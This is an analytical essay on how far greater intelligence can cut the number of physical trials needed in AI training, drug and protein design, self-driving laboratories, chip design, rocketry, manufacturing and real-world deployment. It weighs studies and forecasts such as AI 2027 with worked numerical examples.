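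Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *ProRL*. After they trained a model for longer and on a wider range of tasks, it solved some tasks that the original had failed on every try. Other researchers objected to counting a task as solved if any try gives the right answer, since an untrained model can reach that answer by faulty reasoning. The objection matters most for problems with short answers. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random has a 63% chance of getting it right at least once in a thousand tries.

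Both sides may be right about the training they studied. Short training could mainly reduce the number of attempts a model needs, while longer training could also add some ability. The experiments used fairly small models, so they are weak evidence about the largest systems of late 2026. Needing fewer attempts is useful whenever each one takes a lot of time or money, even if the model could have succeeded without the training given unlimited attempts.

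The tasks that the original model has no chance of solving matter more for forecasting. If training only reduces the number of attempts a model needs, more training won't make those tasks possible, and progress on them will need new data, larger models or better methods.

### Reliability and task length

People who use AI for their work often want it to succeed the first time. The research organisation METR introduced a measure of this called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, where length is the time a skilled human would need. In 2025 METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour at 50% success but only about 15 minutes at 80%. Newer models can complete much longer tasks, so the ratio between the two horizons is more useful here than their absolute lengths.

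METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, in which the odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer. With a fourfold gap between the horizons, the odds equal the 50% horizon divided by the length of the task. For a model with a one-hour horizon this gives:

| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| About 7 minutes | 90% |
| About 36 seconds | 99% |

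The bottom row goes well beyond what the data can support, since a few faulty test tasks would hide a 99% success rate. But the general pattern explains how a system can do impressive work and still be hard to rely on. A company that needs 99% reliability and can't check the results may have to use the system for tasks much shorter than its headline horizon.

If a model solves 50% of one-hour tasks on the first try, a second try would raise that to 75% only if the model had a 50% chance on every task. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, a second try adds nothing. The model's 50% time horizon is one hour in both cases, so it can't be used to work out how many tries the model needs.

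### When retries are cheap

An agent can make up for being unreliable by retrying if it can recognise a success and its failures do no harm. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) argues similarly that AI reasoning is reliable when the model already knows enough about the field and its answers can be verified.

They also report how much retries can cost. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test with puzzles instead of games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 31% right at $0.81 per task. A program that made it check and revise its answers raised this to 54%, at $31 per task. If the model had a 31% chance on every task and could always identify a right answer, three independent tries would have solved 67%. The program solved fewer at 38 times the original cost, so either many puzzles were too hard for the model or it couldn't reliably identify right answers.

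The less often an agent succeeds, the more accurate its checker has to be. Suppose an agent succeeds 2% of the time, and a checker passes every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 tries, the checker passes 20 right answers and 49 wrong ones, so an agent that stops at the first answer to pass will be wrong 71% of the time. If the checker passes only one wrong answer in a thousand, this falls to about 5%. Lean almost never passes a faulty proof, so mathematicians who use it can let an agent fail thousands of times. In most offices, though, somebody has to review the work, and each review takes time.

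Failures that do damage have the same effect as a bad checker. If one failure in twenty destroys the only prototype, an agent that succeeds on 2% of tries has a 71% chance of destroying it before succeeding. For an agent that succeeds on 50% of tries, the chance is about 5%. So greater ability helps most where failure would do serious damage, but people will also be slowest to let the agent practise there.

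DiG-bench is a set of text games in which a player has to discover hidden rules and can lose only a few lives. Zeng and colleagues tested Astra on 21 of these games at medium reasoning effort. It won 11 games and lost 96 lives with a basic harness, compared with 19 games and 34 lives with their program-writing harness. Some of the games have a creative mode, in which the player can set up situations and experiment. An agent can fail there any number of times without losing a life, but the practice is useful only if the creative mode follows the same rules as the real game.

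## Laboratory science and drug development

AI has greatly reduced the number of molecules a laboratory has to make before one binds to its target, but it has not yet clearly raised the share of drugs that help patients. Developers usually start by looking for a molecule that acts on the right part of the body. They improve it, test it in cells and animals, and then test it on people in three phases. AI reduces the number of attempts most during the initial search.

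### Designing molecules that bind

Many drugs work by binding to a particular protein, called the target, and changing what it does. Antibodies, which the immune system makes, are good at this. Laboratories traditionally found new antibodies by testing huge numbers of candidates and keeping those that bound to the target. A candidate that binds is a *hit*, and each candidate that the laboratory makes and tests is one trial.

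The Chai Discovery Team's *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) describes Chai-2, an AI model that designs antibodies from scratch. It produced up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets, and 16% of the designs bound to their targets. Design and testing together took under two weeks. With earlier computational methods, laboratories had to screen thousands to millions of designs to find hits reliably. Chai Discovery, which developed the model, says earlier methods usually had a hit rate below 0.1%. At that rate, finding one hit takes over 1,000 designs on average, compared with about six at 16%.

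However, the company also says that only about half of the targets produced a hit. If every design had a 16% chance of binding, 20 designs would have produced a hit on about 97% of the targets. Chai-2's chance of success must therefore have varied a lot from target to target, as Astra's did across the Erdős problems. On the targets with at least one hit, roughly a third of the designs bound. On the others, 20 designs weren't enough, and nobody knows whether 40 or even 40,000 would have been.

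The size of the improvement also depends on what the designs are compared with. GEN's *Absci Eyes IND for Platform's First De Novo Antibody within Two Years* reports that designs from Absci, another antibody company, bound 5 to 30 times as often as randomly chosen human antibodies. Random selection is easier to beat than the best existing design method.

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) gives more detail about a similar task. Two of Anthropic's models designed miniproteins, which are much smaller than antibodies, with 30 designs per target in each campaign. The models chose where on the target to bind, ran open-source design programs and ranked the results. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the designs. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound to their target, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that bound. The results varied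 widely by target, with 72 of 90 designs binding to one and none of 90 binding to another.

A hit in this study could bind very weakly. Chemists measure the strength of binding by the concentration at which half the binding sites are full, so a lower concentration means tighter binding. The number of designs needed per hit depends heavily on where a laboratory draws the line:

| What counts as a hit | Designs that qualify | Designs per hit |
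|---|---|---|
| Any confirmed binding | 354 | 3.7 |
| Below 100 nanomolar | 194 | 6.8 |
| Below 10 nanomolar | 90 | 15 |
| Below 1 nanomolar | 42 | 31 |

(For about a quarter of the binders, these figures may overstate the strength, because the target has several places to grip.)

Early campaigns of this kind screened 10,000 to 100,000 designs, so even 31 is a big improvement. But specialised design programs had already brought the number down to tens or hundreds before a general-purpose model ran them. The best evidence that Claude added something comes from a target called RBX1, where 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in an open competition. Shanehsazzadeh warns that this isn't a controlled comparison. Claude's reading list also included the competition's results.

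The study also gives some idea of how far extra computing can replace physical trials. When one of the models worked on a single target at a time, with 2.8 times the computing budget per target, it needed 2.7 designs per hit instead of 3.8. That is more than a quarter fewer, though some of the reduction may have come from the narrower focus rather than the bigger budget.

### What AlphaFold removed

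Designers need to know the shape of the target protein. They once had to measure it, for example by growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them, which could take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the protein's sequence of building blocks, and for many proteins the prediction is good enough to start designing. It was trained on shapes that laboratories had measured over decades, so the saving depended on those earlier trials.

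Newer versions of AlphaFold and similar programs also predict how two proteins fit together, so designers can reject many candidates without making them. In Shanehsazzadeh's study, Claude ranked the designs in each of 41 lists, largely on the basis of such predictions. Its top-ranked design bound in 20 of the lists (49%), compared with 28% of all the designs in those lists. Claude's rankings were no better than ranking by the prediction scores alone, which suggests that general reasoning added little at this step.

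The predictions were much worse at showing which targets would be difficult. The three worst targets, including one on which none of 90 designs bound, had typical scores of 0.68 to 0.70. A target on which 54 of 90 designs bound scored 0.72. A laboratory could not have known from those scores that this target needed two designs while the one with no successes needed more than 90.

Somebody still has to measure whether a design binds, how tightly, and whether it also sticks to other proteins. Some designs fail before they reach these tests, and one of the two laboratories could not produce usable amounts of 61 of them. A molecule can pass all these tests and still do nothing useful, because binding to a protein doesn't always change the course of a disease.

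### A discovery in other people's data

An AI system can sometimes find something new without a new experiment. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (September 2026) reports such a finding in viruses that infect bacteria. AI agents were looking for unusual versions of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů*, a Czech news report, about 950 agents searched a database of 1.94 billion groups of similar proteins in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20. Without being told to look for repeats, one agent noticed short stretches of DNA repeating at regular intervals next to the gene for one of these enzymes. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

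Anthropic's scientists then looked at data another group published in 2022. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* explains that those data showed that infected bacteria make many small RNA molecules from the repeats. The scientists confirmed this with their own experiment in *E. coli*. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or established what the system does. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes a biologist's widely shared objection that finding an odd group of genes is often the easy part, and that working out what it does is the real discovery.

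Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group made the discovery first. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* adds that he had studied the enzymes for four years. His group had found the RNA molecules over a year earlier by analysing the same 2022 data. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis to Claude and worries that Anthropic used them for training. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

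If Anthropic is right, two groups independently found the same pattern in the same public data. That would support Yudkowsky's unstated premise that existing observations are often relevant to questions people haven't answered yet. If Mestre's suspicion is right, the agents had a large hint. Either way, there is no sign that Claude needed fewer experiments than people, because the Copenhagen group also worked from existing data. The agents may have saved a lot of time, though. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports Anthropic's claim that such a search would take an expert weeks to months. Comparing 21 hours with Mestre's four years would be unfair, since a doctoral project includes much more than one search.

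### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

When the existing data run out, a self-driving laboratory uses an algorithm to choose the next experiment and robots to carry it out. The usual method is Bayesian optimisation. The algorithm starts with a few results and fits a model that predicts the result of every untested combination of settings, with a margin of uncertainty. It then picks the combination that looks most worth trying, runs it, and updates the model.

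Suppose a chemist wants the highest yield from a reaction, and the best so far is 70%. The model predicts a yield of 72% at one temperature, with almost no uncertainty. At another it predicts 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. One common rule picks the setting with the largest expected improvement, which is the average gain over the best result so far, counting any worse result as a gain of zero. That comes to 2 points for the first temperature and about 3.8 for the second. The algorithm therefore tries the second temperature, despite its lower predicted yield, because the actual yield there could be well above 72%.

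*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies that measured how many experiments self-driving labs save. The median saving was sixfold, and the range was 1.3-fold to 100-fold. A random search needs 69 experiments for an even chance of finding a setting in the best 1%. A sixfold saving would cut that to about 12.

Most of the studies used random search for comparison, but chemists don't choose their experiments at random. Only one of the 33 figures in the review compares Bayesian optimisation with people, and it shows the smallest saving. The experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for a synthesis, and the algorithm needed ten. Temperature was the only setting to vary in that problem, and savings tended to be larger in problems with more settings.

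In a harder test, 50 expert chemists competed with the algorithm on a reaction with ten dimensions to search. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the algorithm had overtaken them by the fifteenth. It found the best combination within 50 experiments, and none of the chemists found it. This looks like the difference between starting knowledge and learning rate among students, because the chemists had a better prior but the algorithm made better use of the results. A better prior can also help an algorithm a lot. In one study of plastic structures, an algorithm that started from a computer simulation needed a tenth as many physical experiments as one that started without it.

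Some of the largest savings depend on how the researchers counted. One laboratory ran 150 evenly spread experiments on light-emitting particles, and its algorithm then beat the best of them in four more rounds. The review lists this as a 37.5-fold saving, apparently 150 divided by four. But the algorithm had learned from those 150 experiments and would have needed more than four rounds without them. Another study appears twice, with savings of 18-fold and 56-fold, because the saving depends on which level of performance counts as the goal.

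Adesiji and colleagues also show when the advantage fades. It is usually greatest after 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable setting, or 40 to 80 for four settings. After that, the gap with random search starts to narrow, and if there are enough experiments to test most of the possibilities, their order hardly matters. In their simulations, noise greatly increased the number of experiments needed when the best results lay on a narrow peak. Narrow peaks also required more experiments without noise, although the increase was even larger for random search. In the extreme case, where settings close to the best one show no improvement, the algorithm loses its advantage, as with the lock that only shows whether a guess is right or wrong.

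Even when the algorithm finds a good result sooner, the result may not be much better. In several tests on the plastic structures, the algorithm's best design was only 1.1 to 1.2 times as tough as the best that random search found with the same number of experiments.

*Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025) explains that standard Bayesian optimisation needs a fixed procedure with a clear set of settings and a measurable goal, so researchers often have to simplify their experiments to use it. The paper proposes a version that can also use measurements taken partway through a procedure. That could help a chemist who can see early on that a batch has gone wrong.

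The algorithm also involves the usual trade-off between trials and rounds. If each experiment takes a day, running 12 in a row takes 12 days, while a laboratory with enough equipment could run all 69 random ones in one day. The algorithm can pick several experiments at once, but then it chooses the later ones in each batch with less information.

### Testing drugs on people

Phase 1 trials test a drug on a small group, mainly for safety. Phase 2 is the first real test of whether the drug helps patients, and phase 3 tests this on many more people. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) was the first count of how these drugs did in trials. It found that 80% to 90% succeeded in phase 1, well above the historic industry average, but about 40% succeeded in phase 2, roughly the same as other drugs.

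These percentages come from very few drugs. ProMarket, an economics website, puts the total at about two dozen, and fewer of them had finished phase 2. If four out of ten drugs succeed, for example, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The data are consistent with AI having made phase 2 success much more likely or somewhat less likely.

Another problem is that Jayatunga and colleagues compared drugs from AI-focused companies with industry-wide averages rather than with similar drugs for the same diseases. If those companies chose targets that scientists already understood well, that choice, rather than AI, might explain why their drugs did better. The historical phase 1 success rate also depends on the source. ProMarket gives about half, while IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug makers, gives 40% to 65%.

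More recent evidence doesn't change the picture much. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), US regulators had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug by October 2026. The closest to approval was rentosertib, a treatment for a lung disease. According to a 2025 paper on rentosertib, quoted by IntuitionLabs, AI-discovered drugs had failed in phase 2 about as often as others. The company Schrödinger stopped work on a drug in August 2025 after two patients died from the treatment. None of this evidence includes an updated success rate based on a known number of drugs.

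The difference between the phases has a plausible explanation. Whether a molecule is toxic or stays in the blood long enough depends largely on the molecule itself, and models can learn about these properties from thousands of earlier molecules. Phase 2 also tests whether acting on the chosen target helps people with the disease. Even a perfectly designed drug will fail if the target is wrong, and existing data may not show that in advance.

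### From fewer trials to a faster drug

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, and screening accounts for the first of them. The figures below are only illustrative, but they show what happens if a tenfold cut in trials also makes screening ten times as fast:

| Stage | Months before | Months after |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for a molecule that binds | 12 | 1.2 |
| Improving it and testing it in cells and animals | 36 | 36 |
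| Phase 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Phase 2 | 24 | 24 |
| Phase 3 | 36 | 36 |
| Total | 120 | 109.2 |

The whole programme becomes only 1.1 times as fast. If everything before the first human trial took no time, the programme would still take six years, making it 1.67 times as fast. Much of the time in human trials is spent recruiting patients and waiting for outcomes. Thinking faster doesn't shorten that wait, as Kelly argued about experiments on living things. A more effective drug can help because, by the sample-size formula, a trial needs only a quarter as many patients if the drug's effect is twice as large.

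Most drugs also fail, so a company usually has to start several to get one approved. If half succeed in phase 1, 40% in phase 2 and, by assumption, 60% in phase 3, the average number of trials per successful drug looks like this:

| Success rates | Phase 1 trials | Phase 2 trials | Phase 3 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 40%, 60% | 8.3 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 85%, 40%, 60% | 4.9 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 85%, 80%, 60% | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

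The middle row uses the phase 1 success rate that Jayatunga and colleagues found for AI-discovered drugs. That rate would save over three phase 1 trials per success, but none of the larger trials that follow. To save those, AI would have to get better at predicting which drugs will help patients. The bottom row shows how much difference that could make.

Cheap screening can also speed up drug development by giving a company more drugs to test at once. With the success rates in the middle row, one drug has a 20% chance of getting through all three phases, while ten independent drugs have a 90% chance that at least one does. No individual trial gets shorter, but the company is much less likely to have to start again after six years. However, it has to pay for many more trials, and drugs that share a target aren't independent, because if the target is wrong, even ten excellent antibodies against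 it would probably all fail in phase 2.

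## Hardware engineering and manufacturing

A machine can fail because of how its parts affect each other, even if engineers tested every part before assembling it. Computer chips provide a long record of such failures. A chip company simulates a design for months, then pays a factory to make the first batch, which counts as one attempt. If that batch is good enough for production, the project has achieved *first-silicon success*. If it isn't, the engineers correct the design and pay for another batch (a respin), which counts as another attempt.

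### How often a new chip works first time

Siemens, which sells chip-design software, and the research firm Wilson Research Group regularly survey chip engineers. The figures below come from Siemens' *Part 12* (2023), Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* and Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*.

| Survey | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule |
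|---|---|---|
| Typical of the 20 years before 2022 | about 30% | about two-thirds |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 14.4% | 75% |
| 2026 | 5% | most |

Part of the fall may come from a change in how the survey found participants. *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, from Siemens' training site Verification Academy, says the survey used industry lists until 2022 and a commercial sample provider from 2024, so the older and newer figures aren't strictly comparable. (Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* says the 2024 sample came from industry lists too.) But the rate also fell within each period, from 33% in 2016 (Siemens' *Conclusion*, 2017) to 24% in 2022, and from 14.4% in 2024 to 5% in 2026.

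The latest figure of 5% represents only about 16 successful projects, since Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* includes 320 participants who worked on this type of chip. Sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Many of the participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right.

After a first batch fails, the engineers have a real chip to examine and usually fix most of what was wrong, so a 5% chance of success on the first batch doesn't mean that a project needs 20 batches on average. Siemens' *Part 12* (2019) reports that success with the first batch was getting worse while success with the second was improving.

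### Better tools, harder chips

Tools for checking chip designs have improved greatly. Knowles (2026), in *Siemens, NVIDIA hit chip verification milestone for AI*, describes a system that ran tens of trillions of clock cycles of an Nvidia design within days, before anyone had made the chip. A finished chip running at two billion cycles a second gets through 20 trillion in under three hours, so even this test covers only the start of the chip's working life. Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* reports that first-silicon success stayed at 30% to 33% for years despite large investments in tools and staff.

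The most likely explanation is that companies used the better tools to build more complex chips. Suppose a chip has 100 blocks that all work on their own, and each pair of blocks has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hidden conflict. There are 4,950 pairs, so the chip has only a 0.7% chance of working the first time. Tools that make conflicts ten times rarer raise this to 61%. But if the company uses those tools to build a chip with 316 blocks, there are 49,770 pairs, and the chance falls back to 0.7%.

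The causes of failure also changed. Siemens found that faults in a chip's logic and clock signals were less common in 2018 than in 2012, but that other faults, such as voltage drops and signals that arrive too early or too late, had pushed first-silicon success down. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a finished chip can fail when everything runs together under real conditions, even if every block and the software passed their separate checks.

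Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the 2014 and 2016 surveys found that smaller designs were less likely to work first time. Teams with small chips may check them less thoroughly. Siemens reported that projects in the 2016 survey that had adopted more of the advanced checking methods also had more first-time successes. Small chips also often contain analog circuits, and in 2022 nearly half of the designs with under a million gates needed a respin because of their analog circuits.

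Companies also choose how much failure to accept. Semiconductor Engineering reports that some large chipmakers plan for up to four respins. An executive at the design-software company Cadence says some customers went from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without a matching increase in staff. Harry Foster, who runs the survey, says its results don't establish any single cause for the decline.

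A more intelligent designer should therefore need fewer batches for a given chip, but the number may not fall if she always builds the most ambitious chip she can. A forecaster estimating how many attempts an AI designer would save has to compare designers on the same chip.

The surveys can't yet show whether AI helps. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of participants in the 2026 survey had moved beyond trial projects in using AI to check designs, though only 9% had integrated it broadly. The same survey found a 5% first-silicon success rate, but it defined AI loosely enough to include older machine learning, and the rate might have been even lower without AI.

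Foster thinks experience matters at least as much as talent. He writes in Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* that carmakers and internet companies hired top engineers to design their own chips and did especially badly, because they didn't know which unusual situations tend to ruin a project. He gives no separate success rate for these companies, and his employer sells tools and training to them. Still, his account fits Sourbut's argument that a brilliant newcomer has to acquire research taste. An AI system might get some of that experience from old project records, if chip companies let it read them.

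### Two ways of building a rocket

Rocket builders can analyse a design for years and fly only when failure is unlikely. NASA spent over a decade and more than $20 billion on its Space Launch System before its first flight in November 2022, which sent an uncrewed capsule around the Moon and back.

SpaceX flies early and accepts that it will lose rockets. Its first, the small Falcon 1, failed three times before reaching orbit on its fourth flight in 2008. The much larger Starship had made 15 test flights by 13 November 2026, and the latest ones show how mixed the results can be:

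- Flight 12, in May, was the first with a redesigned rocket. One of the booster's 33 engines shut down on the way up and others failed on the way back, as Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026) reports.
- Flight 13, in July, released 20 satellites, but the booster exploded when it hit the sea. Cameron and Kovac (2026), in *SpaceX launches Starship on successful test flight*, count it as the second success in a row after years of botched tests.
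- Flight 14, in September, was the first to reach orbit. One of the upper stage's six engines failed, and SpaceX cut the mission from ten hours to three, according to WFIT's *SpaceX's Starship launches on first orbital mission from Texas* (2026).
- Flight 15, in November, reached orbit and released 26 satellites. SpaceX had caught the booster with the launch tower's arms on three earlier flights, but this time a fault forced it to ditch the booster at sea, as CBS News' *SpaceX launches milestone Starship flight to demonstrate full reusability of orbit-class rocket* describes.

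Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's massive Starship booster explodes in Gulf of Mexico* reports that all 14 earlier upper stages ended up in the ocean or as wreckage, and that SpaceX had put at least $15 billion of its own money into the project.

SpaceX deliberately sent most of Starship's earlier flights on paths that fell short of orbit, to test engines, heat shields and landings, so Starship did not need 14 attempts to reach orbit. Falcon 1's three losses were failed attempts, because each of those flights was supposed to reach orbit. Comparing Starship with the Space Launch System can't show which method is better, because SpaceX has the harder goal. It is trying to reuse all of Starship, while NASA throws its rocket away after each flight.

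Whether it is cheaper to test a design now or analyse it further first depends mostly on how much a failure costs. Suppose a new rocket has a 25% chance of working if the engineers fly it now, and an 80% chance if they analyse it further. They would need an average of 4 flights to get a success without the analysis and 1.25 with it, so the analysis saves 2.75 flights. That saving is worth up to about $140 million if each flight costs $50 million, and up to $5.5 billion if each flight costs $2 billion.

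The opposite choice can save time. If the analysis takes three years and the team could fly every six months, the 2.75 extra flights take about 16 months, so the team that fails more often reaches orbit sooner.

The same engineers might make four attempts with a cheap rocket and one or two with an expensive one. Few failures can therefore be a sign that each trial was expensive, as with the space probes that Yudkowsky and Soares compare with software. Someone who saw only the number of failures would think the engineers were cleverer when they worked on the expensive rocket.

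Greater intelligence could raise or lower the number of flights. It would make analysis faster, which favours fewer flights, but it might make rockets cheaper to build, which favours more. It could also help SpaceX learn more from each flight. Three of the satellites that Starship released on flight 14 carried cameras to inspect its heat shield, so the flight tested the rocket, delivered a useful cargo and collected extra data.

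### Wright's law

Manufacturers keep learning after a design works. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described a pattern in the cost of aeroplanes that people now call Wright's law. Each time the total number made so far doubles, the cost per unit falls by about the same percentage. The formula is

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

where C(n) is the cost of the nth unit and b determines how quickly the cost falls. A doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). For a 20% fall per doubling, b is about 0.32.

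Suppose the thousandth robot costs $50,000, and the cost falls 20% each time the total number built doubles. The 2,000th then costs $40,000 and the 4,000th costs $32,000. The millionth, about ten doublings after the thousandth, costs about $5,400. But each doubling requires building as many robots as have been built so far, so at a constant rate of production the cost falls more and more slowly.

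People disagree about why products get cheaper as more of them are made. One explanation is that workers and engineers learn by making things, since every unit gives them another chance to find a mistake or a shortcut. Another is that costs fall because larger factories are more efficient, or because materials and machinery improve over time regardless of how much is produced. Lower prices can also lead to more production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

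The data often can't separate these explanations, because production tends to grow steadily. If the total made so far grows by 40% a year, a 20% fall with each doubling of that total looks exactly like a fall of about 10% a year.

The difference matters when a factory expands very quickly. If cumulative output doubles ten times in one year, the cost falls by 89% when the saving comes from making units, but by 10% when it comes only with time. If the saving comes from the size of the factory, the manufacturer gets it as soon as the big factory runs properly, however few units it has made.

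A more intelligent manufacturer might also learn more from each unit. If every doubling of cumulative production cut the cost by 30% instead of 20%, the robots would cost $5,400 after about 75,000 units instead of a million. Those percentages are only an illustration, since Wright's law has no term for the intelligence of the people who run the factory.

### A million robots a month

Patel, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, questioned Alexander and Kokotajlo about physical technology in the same conversation that covered ancient Rome. The superintelligence in AI 2027 still has to learn by doing, unlike the AI in older scenarios that emails a laboratory and starts building nanotechnology right away. Kokotajlo says that his estimate of about a year could turn out to be several years or less than one. He gives three reasons for expecting it to go so quickly:

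1. There would be about a million copies of the AI, which he considers comparable to the world's scientific workforce.
2. Each copy would think 50 to 100 times as fast as a person.
3. Each copy would learn more from an experiment than the best human could.

Kokotajlo considers the last reason the most important, and it is the only one that reduces the number of trials. Suppose a human team needs 20 rounds of testing, each with a week of thinking and a week of running the test, for a total of 40 weeks. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast would need about 20 weeks, because each test still takes a week. If it also needed only four rounds, it would finish in about four weeks. A million copies would help mainly by running many tests in parallel, which requires laboratories, factories and robots.

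Alexander says the superintelligences would be making a million robots a month about a year after setting out to build them. That is nearly seven times Tesla's car output, which was about 1.8 million in 2024, or 150,000 a month. Alexander puts Tesla's output higher, at about a quarter of the robot figure.

The estimate assumes that an AI company buys existing car factories and converts them. The fastest conversion Alexander and Kokotajlo could find was in the Second World War, when American car companies began making bombers. They took about three years to go from the decision to producing a bomber an hour. Alexander calls the process a "comedy of errors", and he thinks a superintelligence could do it three times as fast if everything went right and a government in an arms race removed bureaucratic obstacles.

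This is weak support for a forecast of one year, which comes from dividing the time taken in the fastest case in history by a guess of three. A bomber an hour is also only about 700 a month, although a bomber is far heavier and has many more parts than a robot. Patel objects that the bombers were much simpler than humanoid robots. Alexander replies that the factories of the time were also much simpler than today's car factories, but a more complicated factory isn't necessarily easier to convert.

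Kokotajlo's stronger point is that several companies already produce humanoid robots, so the factories wouldn't have to wait for somebody to invent one. They might still have to wait for components. If a better robot needs a new chip and each batch takes four months, three batches take the whole year. He is less confident about what comes after the robots, and says nanotechnology could plausibly take much longer.

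### Patel's objections

Patel is sceptical because people often invent things by trying them out before anyone understands why they work. Engineers built steam engines before physicists developed thermodynamics, and he thinks the Wright brothers simply experimented with aeroplanes. Nobody planned the industrial revolution and then worked backwards to the steam engine. He also doubts that most progress comes from researchers, since a worker in a chip factory may find a better way to run a process.

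The inventors in these examples needed trials, but thinking also helped them. James Watt made his most important improvement after he realised that the steam engine wasted heat by warming and cooling the same cylinder on every stroke. When the Wrights' 1901 glider produced less lift than published tables predicted, the brothers tested about 200 small wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel, which was far cheaper than building 200 gliders.

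Kokotajlo replies that if invention were mostly luck, the large AI companies that run the most experiments should make the most progress, but small ones with a clear aim and better researchers have repeatedly overtaken them. A good test would count all the small companies, but he names OpenAI and Anthropic, which succeeded, and leaves out those that had an equally clear aim and failed.

Alexander adds that lucky discoveries usually come to very capable people who are already working on something related. His example is the drug Ozempic, which came out of research on the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard. He suggests that a superintelligence might catalogue every biological molecule in the world and study each one closely. But that would take far more trials than people run now, and the AI could do it because it has more resources rather than because it needs less data.

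Patel's best objection is that technologies depend on each other. If curing cancer requires a detailed computer model of a cell, a million superintelligences in the 1960s would first have had to invent modern computer chips, which took people decades of building better and better factories. Progress can also depend on unrelated industries. For example, the video game industry funded the chips that later made deep learning practical.

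Alexander answers that there may be several ways to cure cancer, and that the AI would look for the one with the fewest obstacles. He also expects superintelligences to work throughout the economy, not just in research. This answer is reasonable where alternatives exist, but extra robots help less where they don't. If ten technologies have to be developed one after another and each takes five rounds of testing, the AI has to wait for 50 rounds, however many laboratories it has.

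Alexander also cites SpaceX and China's rapid growth after Deng Xiaoping's reforms as progress that few people would have predicted. Patel replies that China could copy Western technology, which isn't possible for something that nobody has built yet, and that SpaceX needed two decades of experiments that failed in unexpected ways, even with some of the most capable people in the world. SpaceX abandoned a Starship booster catch after three had succeeded, which supports Patel's point.

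Alexander thinks SpaceX is fast partly because Elon Musk personally presses workers to speed up each component, and that Musk's working hours limit how many components get this attention. A superintelligence could assign a separate copy of itself to each of a rocket's 10,000 parts. That might well improve the parts a great deal, but the copies would also have to find out how their parts affect each other, and 10,000 parts make about 50 million pairs.

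## Deployment in firms and on public roads

A product that passes every test can still fail in use, because customers and passers-by do things that its designers never thought to test. Some researchers argue that AI systems can learn to handle such behavior only by working in real firms and on real streets, at the pace of the people there. If they are right, deployment requires many trials, and a more intelligent system would still need most of them.

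Narayanan and Kapoor take this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and spreading those products through the economy, and expect each to have its own timescale. They expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do where mistakes could cause serious harm.

### Learning on the job

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, defended this "speed limit" in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The magazine *Asterisk* published it in April 2025. One of their examples is an AI agent that books travel. Narayanan says that programmers won't always have to write rules for unusual cases, because the agent can learn to handle them. But it will often have to learn by doing real tasks in real organisations. The developer has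 to wait for the unusual cases to come up, and customers may not want to suffer from the agent's mistakes.

Much of what an organisation's staff know isn't written down. A clerk may know that one supplier always delivers late and another ignores email. An AI system could learn this by placing orders and waiting, or it could ask her. Asking still counts as an attempt, and it only works if the clerk knows the answer, but it takes a minute instead of a month. A more intelligent system would presumably think of asking more often.

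Narayanan also thinks the harm errors do explains much of why agents work well at some tasks and not others. A research tool that writes a poor report wastes some of the reader's time, while a shopping agent that orders the wrong thing wastes money. Developers can therefore release the research tool, and learn from its failures, much earlier.

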